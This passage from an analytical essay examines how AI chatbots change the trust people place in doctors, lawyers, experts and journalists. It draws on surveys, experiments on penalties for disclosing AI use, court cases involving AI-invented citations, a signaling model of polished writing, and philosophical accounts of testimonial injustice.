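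The 82.5% can't be read as the share of patients who hide their chatbot use during appointments, because the survey didn't check that an appointment had followed and recruited people mainly through Instagram, partly from an account about AI. But the reasons people gave suggest a problem. If a patient stays silent to protect her doctor's authority, he can't explain why the chatbot was wrong or learn that it was right. She then has to decide alone which of them to believe, based on how accurate she thinks the chatbot is. Among the patients Ding and Wang interviewed, those who did mention the AI generally said their doctors reacted well and explained more.

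In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose that future chatbots could mediate between patients and clinicians throughout a course of care. A doctor who could see what the chatbot had said would at least know which disagreements to address.

### Why trust in chatbots and doctors can rise together

After their interviews, Ding and Wang surveyed 546 people who had both asked an AI about their health and seen a health professional in the previous six months. Respondents trusted doctors slightly more than chatbots as sources of health information (3.82 versus 3.66 out of 5). Those who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also tended to trust doctors more (correlation of 0.49).

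This could mean that the doctor and chatbot usually agree, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that overrating a chatbot lowers the doctor's credibility. Agreement helps the doctor's credibility most when the patient starts with doubts. If she thinks her doctor is right 70% of the time and her chatbot 80%, and their errors are independent, agreement should make her 90% confident in the doctor's answer.

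To see whether agreement could explain the result, Ding and Wang split the relationship into parts. A person who rated the AI's quality one point higher also rated trust in doctors 0.48 points higher on average:

$$0.48 \approx 0.25 + (0.69 \times 0.15) + (0.65 \times 0.20)$$

The first product represents agreement between the AI and the doctor. People who rated the AI one point higher also rated the match between its assessments and the doctor's 0.69 points higher on average, and each additional point on that match rating was associated with 0.15 points more trust in doctors. The second product is calculated the same way, using ratings of how much the AI had helped people understand their doctors' reasoning. Neither agreement nor understanding accounts for the remaining 0.25, so together they explain at most about half of the relationship.

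These numbers don't show that good AI explanations cause people to trust doctors. Someone who already trusts her doctor may think well of an AI because it says what the doctor said. The calculation is based on the assumption that influence runs from the AI to the doctor, which can't be tested here because respondents answered all the questions at the same time. The chatbot conversation and the appointment also didn't have to concern the same illness.

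Some people may also be more trusting in general, or give high marks to everything. If half of the respondents answer 4 to every question and the other half answer 3, their ratings of AI and doctors will correlate perfectly, even if neither rating affects the other. Every pair of the survey's six main measures had a correlation between 0.44 and 0.63, as we would expect if such habits contributed. The researchers didn't adjust for age, education, health or anything else that might affect both ratings, and they describe their results as associations.

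The survey also included only people who had recently been to an appointment. It would therefore have missed some of the people most relevant to the question, such as anyone who lost faith in doctors after a chatbot contradicted one, and who then avoided appointments for a year.

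## How AI use affects the standing of professionals and whole fields

Clients may think less of a doctor or lawyer who uses a chatbot. AI can also hurt professionals who never use it, because once almost anyone can produce a polished analysis, writing one no longer shows much expertise.

### The penalty for using AI

For *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor in January 2025. One group's advertisement did not mention AI. Each of the other three groups saw a version stating that the doctor used AI, either for administration, for diagnosis or for treatment.

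| Average rating (1–5) | AI not mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every AI version scored lower on every measure, but the differences are small. The largest drop in competence, from 3.85 to 3.58, is equivalent to about one person in four lowering their rating by a point while everyone else's stayed the same. If we picked one participant at random from each of those two groups, the one who saw no mention of AI would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, splitting ties evenly, compared with 50% if mentioning AI had no effect.

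Even AI use for administration lowered the ratings, though it presumably does not make a doctor worse at diagnosis. Ratings did not differ reliably among the three AI versions, so participants may have reacted more to the mention of AI than to what the doctor used it for.

Readers of an advertisement that doesn't mention AI may assume that the doctor uses it anyway. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by comparing doctors who "use" AI tools for diagnosis and treatment with doctors who "never use" them. The 1,030 American participants again rated the AI users as less competent and less warm. They also said they would pay less, travel less far and wait fewer days to see one. The statement about AI explained about 5% of the variation in competence ratings and 7% in willingness to make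 an appointment.

The doctor's age, gender and race made no clear difference to the penalty, but participants under 45 penalised AI use more than older ones did. The researchers had not planned the comparison by participant age, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, the penalty may not fade just because more people have grown up with chatbots.

Patients who already know their doctor may care less about whether the doctor uses AI. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports on online discussions with 42 American patients in late 2022. Most said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some said it would improve because it would show that the doctor was keeping up to date. One patient said trust came from years of personal contact. These patients were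 discussing specialised tools, such as a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs, and predicting their own reactions, which people can get wrong. Still, the two experiments probably overstate the effect on a long-standing patient's opinion, because an advertisement gives readers almost no other information about the doctor.

### The same penalty at work

Engineers faced a similar penalty in an experiment published by CAMO, a research centre at the University of Hong Kong. In the experiment, 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) report in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* that reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed she had used AI.

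This penalty could be partly reasonable. Working code is weaker evidence of a programmer's skill if an AI helped write it, so a reviewer can lower his estimate of her skill without thinking any less of the code. But that doesn't explain why the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The reasoning also applies poorly to medicine, where patients mainly need a correct diagnosis, whether or not the doctor had help.

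Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found the penalty among office workers as well. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes the four experiments. In one, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups, so the penalty isn't just for needing help.

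In another experiment, 1,718 people played hiring managers whose pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while managers who often used AI were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. The penalty for using AI also disappeared when the task clearly suited AI, such as writing personalised emails. These results are hard to reconcile with the larger penalty among younger people in the doctor experiment. Perhaps people who know chatbots well trust them to write emails but not to make diagnoses.

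*The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports that disclosing AI use lowered trust in supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. A professional could avoid this loss of trust by saying nothing, but the research suggests that trust falls further if someone else reveals the AI use later, according to PsyPost's *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*.

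Let D be the trust a professional loses by disclosing her AI use, E the larger loss if someone exposes it, and q the chance of exposure. Silence costs her less on average when

$$qE < D$$

If being caught using AI damages a professional's reputation twice as much as disclosing it, silence does less damage on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one half. A professional who thinks only of her reputation will often keep quiet, and her clients will not know which work to check more carefully.

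### Invented citations in court

The best-known exposures of professionals' AI use come from courts. In Kohls v. Ellison, a satirist and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with an expert declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and misinformation. Nobody could find two of the 12-page declaration's 15 citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). A third citation named the wrong authors.

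According to a summary by the law firm Dechert (2024), Hancock explained that he had asked GPT-4o to draft paragraphs from his bullet points. He had left the word "cite" in them as a reminder to add references, and GPT-4o supplied references itself.

In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the expert's declaration. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* quotes her conclusion that relying on fake sources "shatters his credibility with this court". She objected that he had not checked the AI's output. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* notes that she did not object to his using AI for research.

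Most of Hancock's citations may have been fine, and his opinion about deepfakes may have been right. But a judge who finds two invented articles learns that the expert did not check his references, and she cannot easily tell what else he left unchecked. Like Goldman's novice, she has to judge the claims she can't verify by the few she can.

Even a minor AI error can damage an expert's credibility. In a copyright case against Anthropic, the company's side used a language model to format citations, and it changed the citation of a real article to a nonexistent one by people who had never written together. A link elsewhere in the filing led to the right article, so the evidence was sound, but the court struck out the paragraph and found that the mistake undermined the expert's whole declaration.

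Two other cases that Greenberg Traurig describes suggest that courts want experts who use AI to be able to defend their conclusions themselves. In a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had checked his calculations with a chatbot but could not recall his prompts or explain its sources. The court rejected his valuation, which it also considered speculative for other reasons. In Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools, the expert wrote his report from decades of experience and only then used a language model to confirm his findings, so he could have defended the report without it. The court let him testify.

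### How many cases there are, and whose

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It listed 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that Lee's separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

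The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models. Some of the fall may not be real, because the recent counts may grow as he finds more cases. His database now has 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it had when 2025 ended, presumably because he kept finding older decisions.

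Errors could also remain as common even if chatbots invent fewer cases. Fan and colleagues found that web search corrects a chatbot's references far more fully than the claims attached to them. A real case that does not support the argument is harder to notice than an invented one. Charlotin records both kinds of error. In one British tribunal decision from November 2025, a lawyer had cited one invented case and misrepresented four others.

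Only a small minority of lawyers appear to be involved in these cases. Most of the 2,334 cases involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Professionals can therefore account for at most about 1,170 cases worldwide, and the United States alone has more than a million lawyers. Many of them use AI. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in summer 2026 said they used it at work. Courts do not catch every invented citation, but even ten times as many cases would involve only a small minority of the profession. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

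So far, courts have directly punished individuals. Provinzino excluded one expert's declaration, and in Mata v. Avianca, the first famous case, a judge sanctioned the two lawyers who had filed material ChatGPT had made up. But other professionals now carry a smaller burden. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their experts whether they used AI and how they checked its output. The New York court went further and held that lawyers must disclose AI use in expert evidence and that courts should hold a special hearing on such evidence. Careful experts have to answer these questions too, because a court cannot tell in advance which experts were careless.

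Counts of court decisions can't show whether clients have come to trust lawyers less. That would take a survey of trust in lawyers before and after the invented citations became known, or an experiment that showed only some participants a story about invented citations and then asked all of them about lawyers in general. Such errors are rare, so they give clients little reason to trust the profession less. Clients might do so anyway, because they hear about the lawyers who filed invented citations and not about the many more who didn't.

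AI-invented references may lower the standing of science as a whole. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented ones. The errors are spread thinly over many papers, though they are more common among small teams and researchers early in their careers. Readers therefore can't avoid them by ignoring a few careless people. A reader who can't check every reference has more reason to trust papers less in general, including those whose authors checked everything. Yin measured references, not trust, so this is an argument about how readers should respond.

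### When polish stops marking expertise

A professional can lose credibility even if nobody suspects her of using AI or finds a mistake in her work. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the writer of an analysis is an expert or not. If 90% of experts and 20% of other people can write a polished analysis, then seeing one should make her 82% confident that the writer is an expert:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.20} = 0.82$$

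Suppose AI raises these shares to 95% and 85%. The same calculation then gives 53% (0.95/1.80), barely above the reader's estimate before she saw the text.

The experts' writing has improved slightly, but readers believe them less. To see how much less, we also need to consider the unpolished texts. A reader of one of these should be 11% confident without AI (0.10/0.90) and 25% confident with it (0.05/0.20).

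| Reader's average confidence that the writer is an expert (%) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| When the writer is an expert | 75 | 51 |
| When the writer is not | 25 | 49 |
| All writers | 50 | 50 |

Experts lose about as much credibility as non-experts gain. The average stays at 50%, so a survey measuring only people's trust in writers in general would show no change.

But AI doesn't always have this effect. Suppose that, without AI, 30% of experts and 10% of others can write an outstanding analysis, and that AI raises these shares to 80% and 15% because only experts know what to ask for. An outstanding analysis would then raise the reader's confidence that the writer is an expert to 84%, compared with 75% without AI.

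### Does AI cheapen talk?

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, turned this idea into a general model and tested it on job applications and startup pitches. In the model, the quality of a pitch is

$$s = a + e_n + G\,e_g + \epsilon$$

Here a is the writer's effort, eₙ is her expertise, e_g is how much AI improves her pitch, and ε is chance. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The evaluator sees only s and has to estimate eₙ. Writers face the same incentives and in equilibrium make the same effort, so effort does not help the evaluator tell them apart.

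If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, the evaluator could simply subtract it. The trouble is that AI helps some people more than others, and she doesn't know whom. Her average squared error is

$$(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_n^2$$

where σₙ² is the variance of expertise and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. What happens to ρ depends mainly on the covariance between expertise and the AI's help, which is positive if AI helps experts more than others and negative if it helps them less.

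To illustrate the model, the researchers set the variances of expertise and chance to 1 and the variance of the AI's help to 2. Without AI, ρ² is then 1/2 and the evaluator's error is 0.50. With AI, and a covariance of c,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(1+c)^2}{4+2c}$$

If the AI's help is unrelated to expertise (c = 0), it adds noise and the error rises to 0.75. If c is 1, the error falls to 0.33. AI makes the evaluator more accurate once c exceeds about 0.62. In principle, her accuracy could also improve if AI helped non-experts so much more that she could recognise experts by their worse pitches, but the researchers think this unlikely.

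Cowgill and colleagues ran their experiments with ChatGPT in 2023. They recruited 343 people who had worked in one of two fields, such as data science or management consulting. Each wrote one pitch for a job or startup in their own field and one in the other, so that everyone was an expert once and a non-expert once. They could then rewrite both pitches with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing read the pitches and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. These judges knew which pitches came from writers with access to ChatGPT.

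ChatGPT made the pitches look better and more alike. Their average quality rating rose from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and their reading level rose from that of a final-year high school student to that of a final-year college student. But evaluators' average estimate of the probability that the writer was an expert was 45% with or without ChatGPT, as we would expect from the example above.

The researchers report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4–9%. The 4% is an increase in evaluators' uncertainty, which is highest when they answer 50%, and the 9% is an increase in the logarithm of their squared error. Neither figure is the share of people whom evaluators misjudged. The 9% drops to about 8% when the analysis adjusts for differences between writers and between evaluators, and then narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The squared error itself rose only from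 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance.

Those errors are so large that the evaluators would have done better to ignore the pitches and answer 50% every time, for a squared error of 0.25. From the counts in the paper, they gave an expert's pitch a higher probability than a non-expert's about 54% of the time, splitting ties evenly, which is slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. But they were too confident, and it isn't obvious that becoming less confident made them worse off. The experiment therefore shows what AI does to a signal that was nearly useless to begin with. A signal as good as the one in the 90% and 20% example could lose much more of its value.

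Evaluators also seem to have noticed that they could learn less from the pitches. They were willing to pay $39.37 for a background check or market study when the writer had ChatGPT, compared with $37.27 when the writer did not. In a follow-up survey, people who hire said they would most often turn to interviews.

The average combines opposite effects for two groups of writers. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts and raised evaluators' errors by about 19%. Among those from other countries, it helped experts more and cut errors by about 16%. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people with weak English can guide ChatGPT well only in a field whose vocabulary they know. They had expected such a difference, which makes it more credible, but the gain for writers from other countries is clear only in squared error, not in evaluators' uncertainty.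 These writers' pitches also improved less than those of native speakers, although the model predicts that they should improve more.

Today's models may give different results, but it is hard to predict in which direction. In 2023, ChatGPT changed both the content and the style of the pitches, but it raised a measure of language sophistication by about 32% and evaluators' ratings by only 4–6%. The researchers suggest that it may have been less able to supply qualifications and ideas. A stronger model might supply better ideas, which could help non-experts most, but experts may also get more out of it. In an informal demonstration described in the paper, a professional artist and the science presenter Cleo Abram, who had no art training, each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E. The 3,000 people who judged the pictures preferred both participants' work with AI, but the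 artist gained much more by making detailed requests for particular techniques.

### Fields that readers judge by their prose

When readers can't tell experts from others by their writing, they have to rely on the share of writers in the field who are experts. Suppose that share is 20%. With the shares used earlier, a polished analysis should make a reader 53% confident that its writer is an expert if nobody has AI, but only 22% if everybody does. A good writer is then barely more credible than the average writer in her field. If AI also brings in more writers who know little about the subject, that average falls, and so does her credibility.

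This should matter most where readers have little besides the prose to judge by. People can see whether a bridge stands, and software can check a proof. Fewer such tests exist for the work of a philosopher or columnist, so readers have to rely more on credentials, editors and reputation, which are among Goldman's other kinds of evidence. This conclusion is an inference from the arithmetic, and the experiments on prose support only part of it.

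Readers often can't tell AI work from human work in such fields. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave people poems by ChatGPT 3.5 and by well-known poets. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and asked readers to pick his real answer out of five. Experts on Dennett were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, while people without a background in philosophy did little better than guess. The prose still gave some guidance to readers who knew the subject well, though they have the least need to rely on it.

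People who cannot tell AI writing from human writing in a test may still respect poets and philosophers. People may even value human work more when they know who made it. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective and less authentic when they knew that ChatGPT had written it than when they thought another person had. Ruben and colleagues found that a physician's name had a similar advantage. A human name can protect a field's standing in this way only while readers believe that the named person wrote the work.

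Some evidence also suggests that working with AI makes people judge human work more harshly. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) had participants do a creative task with either an AI or what they believed was another person. Those who had worked with the AI then rated someone else's work lower, and did so again in a second experiment where they believed that this person would never see the rating. The experiments concerned strangers' work in general, so they can't show whether readers now hold a particular profession to a higher standard.

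Journalism has the most direct evidence, and that evidence is mixed. In *ChatGPT, Generative AI, and an Epistemic Opportunity for Journalistic Authority*, Perreault, Lewis and Ely studied 94 articles in which journalists discussed chatbots, and interviewed 21 working journalists. They argue that chatbots threaten journalists' authority, because writing is central to the job, but also give journalists a chance to explain what sets their work apart. Their evidence covers what journalists say about themselves, not whether readers agree. The British adults surveyed by Enock and Margetts trusted newspapers less than chatbots, though the survey couldn't establish whether chatbots were the cause.

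Newsrooms' use of AI is easier to link to trust. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes research by Luca Cian and colleagues, which found that readers trust an outlet less the more openly it discloses its use of AI. The article also reports that Business Insider has told its journalists they can use AI to draft stories, possibly without telling readers. Not telling readers may be safer for a single outlet, for the same reason it may be for a single professional. But if someone exposes the practice, readers may also suspect other newspapers, including those whose journalists write every story themselves. The outlet that kept quiet would then bear only part of the loss of trust.

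## Whether professionals who lose credibility are wronged

A newspaper can lose readers' trust because other papers hid their use of AI, and a psychiatrist can lose a patient's trust because ChatGPT gave a wrong diagnosis. Both lose credibility they deserve, but it is less clear that anyone has wronged them. Philosophers who think they have been wronged usually start from an account that Miranda Fricker published in 2007.

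### Fricker's account

In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects Tom Ripley of murdering her fiancé. When she tells her fiancé's father, he answers that "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses the scene to introduce the wrong named in the title. In its central form, a speaker suffers testimonial injustice if and only if she receives a credibility deficit because of the hearer's identity prejudice, meaning a prejudice against a social group she belongs to. The hearer may miss a piece of knowledge, and he also wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things. He need not intend this, and Marge's listener may even think he is being kind.

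Fricker's most serious example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The evidence shows that the attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the white jurors still do not believe him. Fricker calls this injustice systematic because the same prejudice also affects Robinson in work, education and politics. An incidental injustice is limited to one setting. At a conference she describes, scientists disdained the philosophers of science who attended and dismissed what they said. The philosophers suffered a real injustice because of their profession, but it did not affect the rest of their lives. Fricker adds that an incidental injustice can still ruin someone's life if it happens often enough in a project that matters to them.

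Someone can be given less credibility than they deserve without suffering an injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she is talking to, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. He is actually an ethicist employed by a medical department, so when he criticises a theory in her field, she gives his opinion less weight than she should. Her mistake is innocent, and Fricker thinks that even a careless web search would not make it a testimonial injustice, because nothing ethically bad lies behind the misjudgement. A patient who believes her doctor too little because she overrates a chatbot that writes well seems to make much the same kind of mistake.

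### Extending the account to machines

In July 2020, an American hospital discharged a patient named Kathryn while she was still unwell. A system called NarxCare had given her high scores for the risk of misusing opioids, and pharmacies turned her away too. Kathryn knew that she had never misused drugs, but the hospital and pharmacies gave her word less weight than the scores. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that doctors treat such scores as markers of trustworthiness, Fricker's term for the signs by which hearers decide whom to believe, such as being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England.

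Pozzi objects that these scores are a bad reason to disbelieve a patient, though she does not hold that doctors must believe every patient. The scores are based on correlations across a population and use inputs such as the number of doctors a patient has consulted, traumatic events and criminal history. Using criminal history disadvantages racial minorities, because American police watch them more closely. The company does not disclose how it weighs the inputs, so a patient can hardly contest the result. This is even harder for patients with chronic pain, because no X-ray can confirm what they report.

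Unlike NarxCare, which produces scores, a chatbot produces statements that can contradict a person directly. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes four forms of injustice that such systems can cause. Two are testimonial and two are hermeneutical, Fricker's term for injustices that arise when a society lacks the concepts to understand some people's experiences.

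| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model reproduces prejudiced claims from its training text | GPT-3.5 produced false stories for 80 of 100 prompts, including one that families bereaved by a school shooting were actors |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to fabricate material that discredits others | A guide on the forum 4chan explained how to make racist images with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator |
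| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents people because it lacks cultural understanding | Midjourney, an image generator, gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors broad American smiles |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | A model gives some groups worse access to information | GPT-3.5 gave a lower average death toll for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language |

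Testimonial injustice between people starts with the hearer's prejudice. Kay and colleagues hold that when a machine is involved, it requires "a credibility excess assigned to the algorithm", so that people believe the algorithm's account over that of the group it discredits. A reader who has no prejudice against bereaved parents may disbelieve them only because she thinks chatbots are usually right.

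This explains how an unprejudiced reader can pass on an injustice, but not how excess credibility could create one by itself. In both forms of testimonial injustice, prejudice or malice comes first, from the training text or the people who use the model, and the reader's misplaced trust spreads it. If a chatbot mixes up two similar drugs and a patient stops believing the pharmacist who had it right, the trust is misplaced but no prejudice is involved. Kay and colleagues write about marginalised groups and do not claim that pharmacists are victims too.

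In 2026, Bao proposed a version that would cover the pharmacist. "Automation-induced testimonial injustice" occurs when the confident, fluent outputs of language models "systematically deflate the credibility accorded to competing human testimony". The proposal is philosophical and presents no data, and the available experiments support only part of it. In the experiment with Dr. Alex, trust in the doctor was lower when an AI disagreed, but the doctor's recommendation became more credible when the AI agreed, so "systematically" is too strong for now. Even if chatbots did lower trust in professionals on average, some of that trust might have been excessive.

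### When excess for one means a deficit for another

Fricker denies that giving one person too much credibility is normally an injustice to anyone. She argues that credibility, unlike money or health care, is not generally in short supply. José Medina disagrees in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* (2011), where he treats such excess as an undeserved privilege that matters a great deal for justice.

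*Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (Lackey, 2018) shows how giving one person too much credibility can harm another. Lackey imagines male scientists who judge their female colleagues' reliability correctly but overrate their own. Whenever they disagree, the men believe themselves over the women, even though they give the women all the credibility that the evidence supports.

Lackey does not think credibility is always scarce. Two people who disagree about whether a restaurant is open can both remain generally credible, since one of them may just have made a mistake, but they cannot both be right about the restaurant. Similarly, if a doctor and a chatbot disagree about whether a patient should have a mole removed, any extra confidence she gives the chatbot's answer must reduce her confidence in the doctor's. Like Lackey's scientists, she can judge the doctor correctly in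 general and still believe him too little when it matters.

Lackey sees no injustice in overrating a computer, but her example compares beliefs about computers with beliefs about coffee cups. Unlike a doctor, neither object can suffer injustice. Her view that justice depends on how hearers rank people against one another could plausibly cover a doctor whom a patient ranks below a program. The patient's case still differs from that of the male scientists, who overrate themselves out of sexism, because the patient has only misjudged a piece of software.

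### Whether injustice requires prejudice

Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, turns this difference into a general objection. He accepts that AI could lead clinicians to discredit patients, and other people to discredit clinicians. But on Fricker's account, anyone who calls this testimonial injustice has to show that prejudice caused it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, may be a serious failing, but it is not enough, because people can have it without any feelings about doctors or lawyers as a group.

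Prejudice is hard to identify from the outside. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen, 2025) discusses a case that other philosophers have used as an example of epistemic injustice. A doctor is stitching a woman's injuries after childbirth. She says that it really hurts and asks about anaesthetic, and he replies that there is no need because he is nearly finished. Nielsen and colleagues point out that he may have had one stitch left, and that an anaesthetic would have taken at least two more pinpricks. He may have believed her completely and explained himself badly. They found no study that measures how much epistemic injustice occurs in healthcare, and no validated way to measure it. The case of a patient who follows her chatbot's advice instead of her doctor's would be at least as hard to classify.

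One reply is to widen the definition of epistemic injustice. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, counts any case in which someone is wronged as a knower, even an isolated incident unconnected to society's prejudices. In Mollema's example, a woman has good evidence that she did the dishes, but the other person dismisses it because "she never cleans up". This definition can include a client's prejudice against one particular lawyer. It does not settle the pharmacist's case, because it still requires that someone be wronged, and we would need a further reason to think that an honest mistake about a chatbot wrongs the pharmacist.

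A better reply looks at institutions. Miragoli traces AI-based injustice to how societies use these systems, as well as to individual systems that discriminate. Pozzi cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who observed that an institution can exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to. Doctors may have little freedom to ignore a NarxCare score, because the authorities can take legal action against those they consider overprescribers. The system can therefore reduce the doctor's authority as well as the patient's.

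Professionals have the strongest claim to be wronged when an institution gives them no way to challenge an AI's answers. Suppose an insurer pays only for treatments that its AI approves, and doctors can't submit evidence that the AI lacks. Their knowledge becomes useless, even if nobody at the insurer dislikes doctors. A patient who uses a chatbot at home creates no such barrier, since her doctor can explain why the chatbot is wrong and she can change her mind.

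Hummel's verdict on NarxCare also seems to fit the institutional account better than Fricker's. He concludes that the system causes epistemic injustice because it is inaccurate and displaces people who know better. In a validation study he cites, patients wrongly flagged by one of its measures were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. This is strong evidence that the measure is bad, and the unequal errors make it worse. But it does not show that prejudice led anyone to rely on the scores, and Hummel asks others to show this kind of prejudice.

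### Power and past deference

Doctors and lawyers also seem unlikely victims because they usually hold power. A doctor whose patient disbelieves him can still prescribe, and he is unlikely to be denied a mortgage or a fair trial because of the patient's doubts. On Fricker's account, the injustice would therefore not be systematic, but it could still be incidental, as it was for the philosophers of science. A patient who dismisses her doctor because she assumes that all doctors hide cures for money is prejudiced against a profession. If her chatbot had learned the same claim from its training text, this would be amplified testimonial injustice against a doctor.

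A profession's authority does not protect all its members equally. Della Croce (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence*, notes that physicians rightly have more authority than others on medical subjects but are just as prone to stereotypes. Patients hold stereotypes too, so a doctor may judge a patient unfairly because of her age and be judged unfairly by her because of his accent.

Some professionals also had too much credibility to begin with. Lackey discusses the trial of Audrey Edmunds, an American caregiver convicted of reckless homicide in 1996. Doctors testified in such cases that bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the retina and brain swelling could occur together only if a baby had been shaken. Nobody claimed to have seen Edmunds shake the child, but the testimony was enough for a sentence of eighteen years. From 2001, research showed that infections and other illnesses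 could produce the same symptoms. In Lackey's view, courts gave these experts so much credibility that almost nothing the defence said could outweigh it.

Less deference to the doctors would have been better there, but a chatbot might not have reduced it, because a model trained on the medical texts of 1996 would probably have given the same answers as the doctors.

Excessive trust can burden a professional. Fricker describes an overworked general practitioner whose patients ask him questions that only a specialist could answer properly. They have nobody else to ask and assume he knows, while he worries that his best guess will mislead them. If those patients learned from a chatbot that he can be wrong about rare diseases, he would lose some credibility and might well be relieved.

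### Warranted and unwarranted loss

Whether a loss of deference is warranted depends on how reliable the professional and the chatbot are on the question at hand. In the earlier calculation, a patient believed the chatbot was 95% accurate when it was actually 80% accurate. When it disagreed with her doctor, her confidence in the doctor fell from 85% to 23%. Had she known the chatbot's true accuracy, her confidence should have fallen only to 59%. So 26 points of the 62-point drop were warranted, and the other 36 came from overrating the chatbot. If the chatbot had been 95% accurate, the whole drop would have been warranted.

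Hummel makes the same point about AI in medicine. People can give unearned authority to human experts, just as critics worry they do to machines. He cites Morten Fibieger Byskov, who argues that someone can suffer epistemic injustice only on subjects about which she has relevant knowledge. Airline passengers care how the pilot flies the plane, but the pilot does them no injustice by ignoring their advice. If a validated system were much better than any doctor at some narrow prediction, ignoring a doctor's opinion on it might not be an injustice either.

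Much of this argument depends on the words "validated" and "narrow". Hummel separates deciding what counts as a medical problem and what treatment should achieve from solving the problem once people have agreed on it. An accurate program may deserve deference only on the second task. For example, even if a chatbot could predict very well whether a tenant would win in court, that would be no reason to ignore a solicitor who says that the tenant mainly wants to stay on good terms with her landlord.

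A patient can also be reasonable in trusting a doctor less than the doctor deserves. Fricker says that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence. A patient who has read about a model's high test scores has some evidence for trusting it, even if it does far worse with what she types in. Lackey objects that we are also responsible for evidence we should have had. If Lackey's daughter is supposed to bring the cat in each night but never checks because she is texting friends, the daughter's belief that the cat is indoors is not justified. It seems harsh to apply this to a patient who has never heard of the gap between test scores and ordinary use, but much fairer to apply it to a hospital that buys such a system or the company that advertises the score.

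### Professionals whose credibility was already low

Even if most doctors suffer no injustice, chatbots might add to an injustice that some professionals already face. A woman lawyer or a doctor with a foreign accent may start with less credibility than equally good colleagues. However, such professionals do not necessarily lose the most credibility when a chatbot contradicts them.

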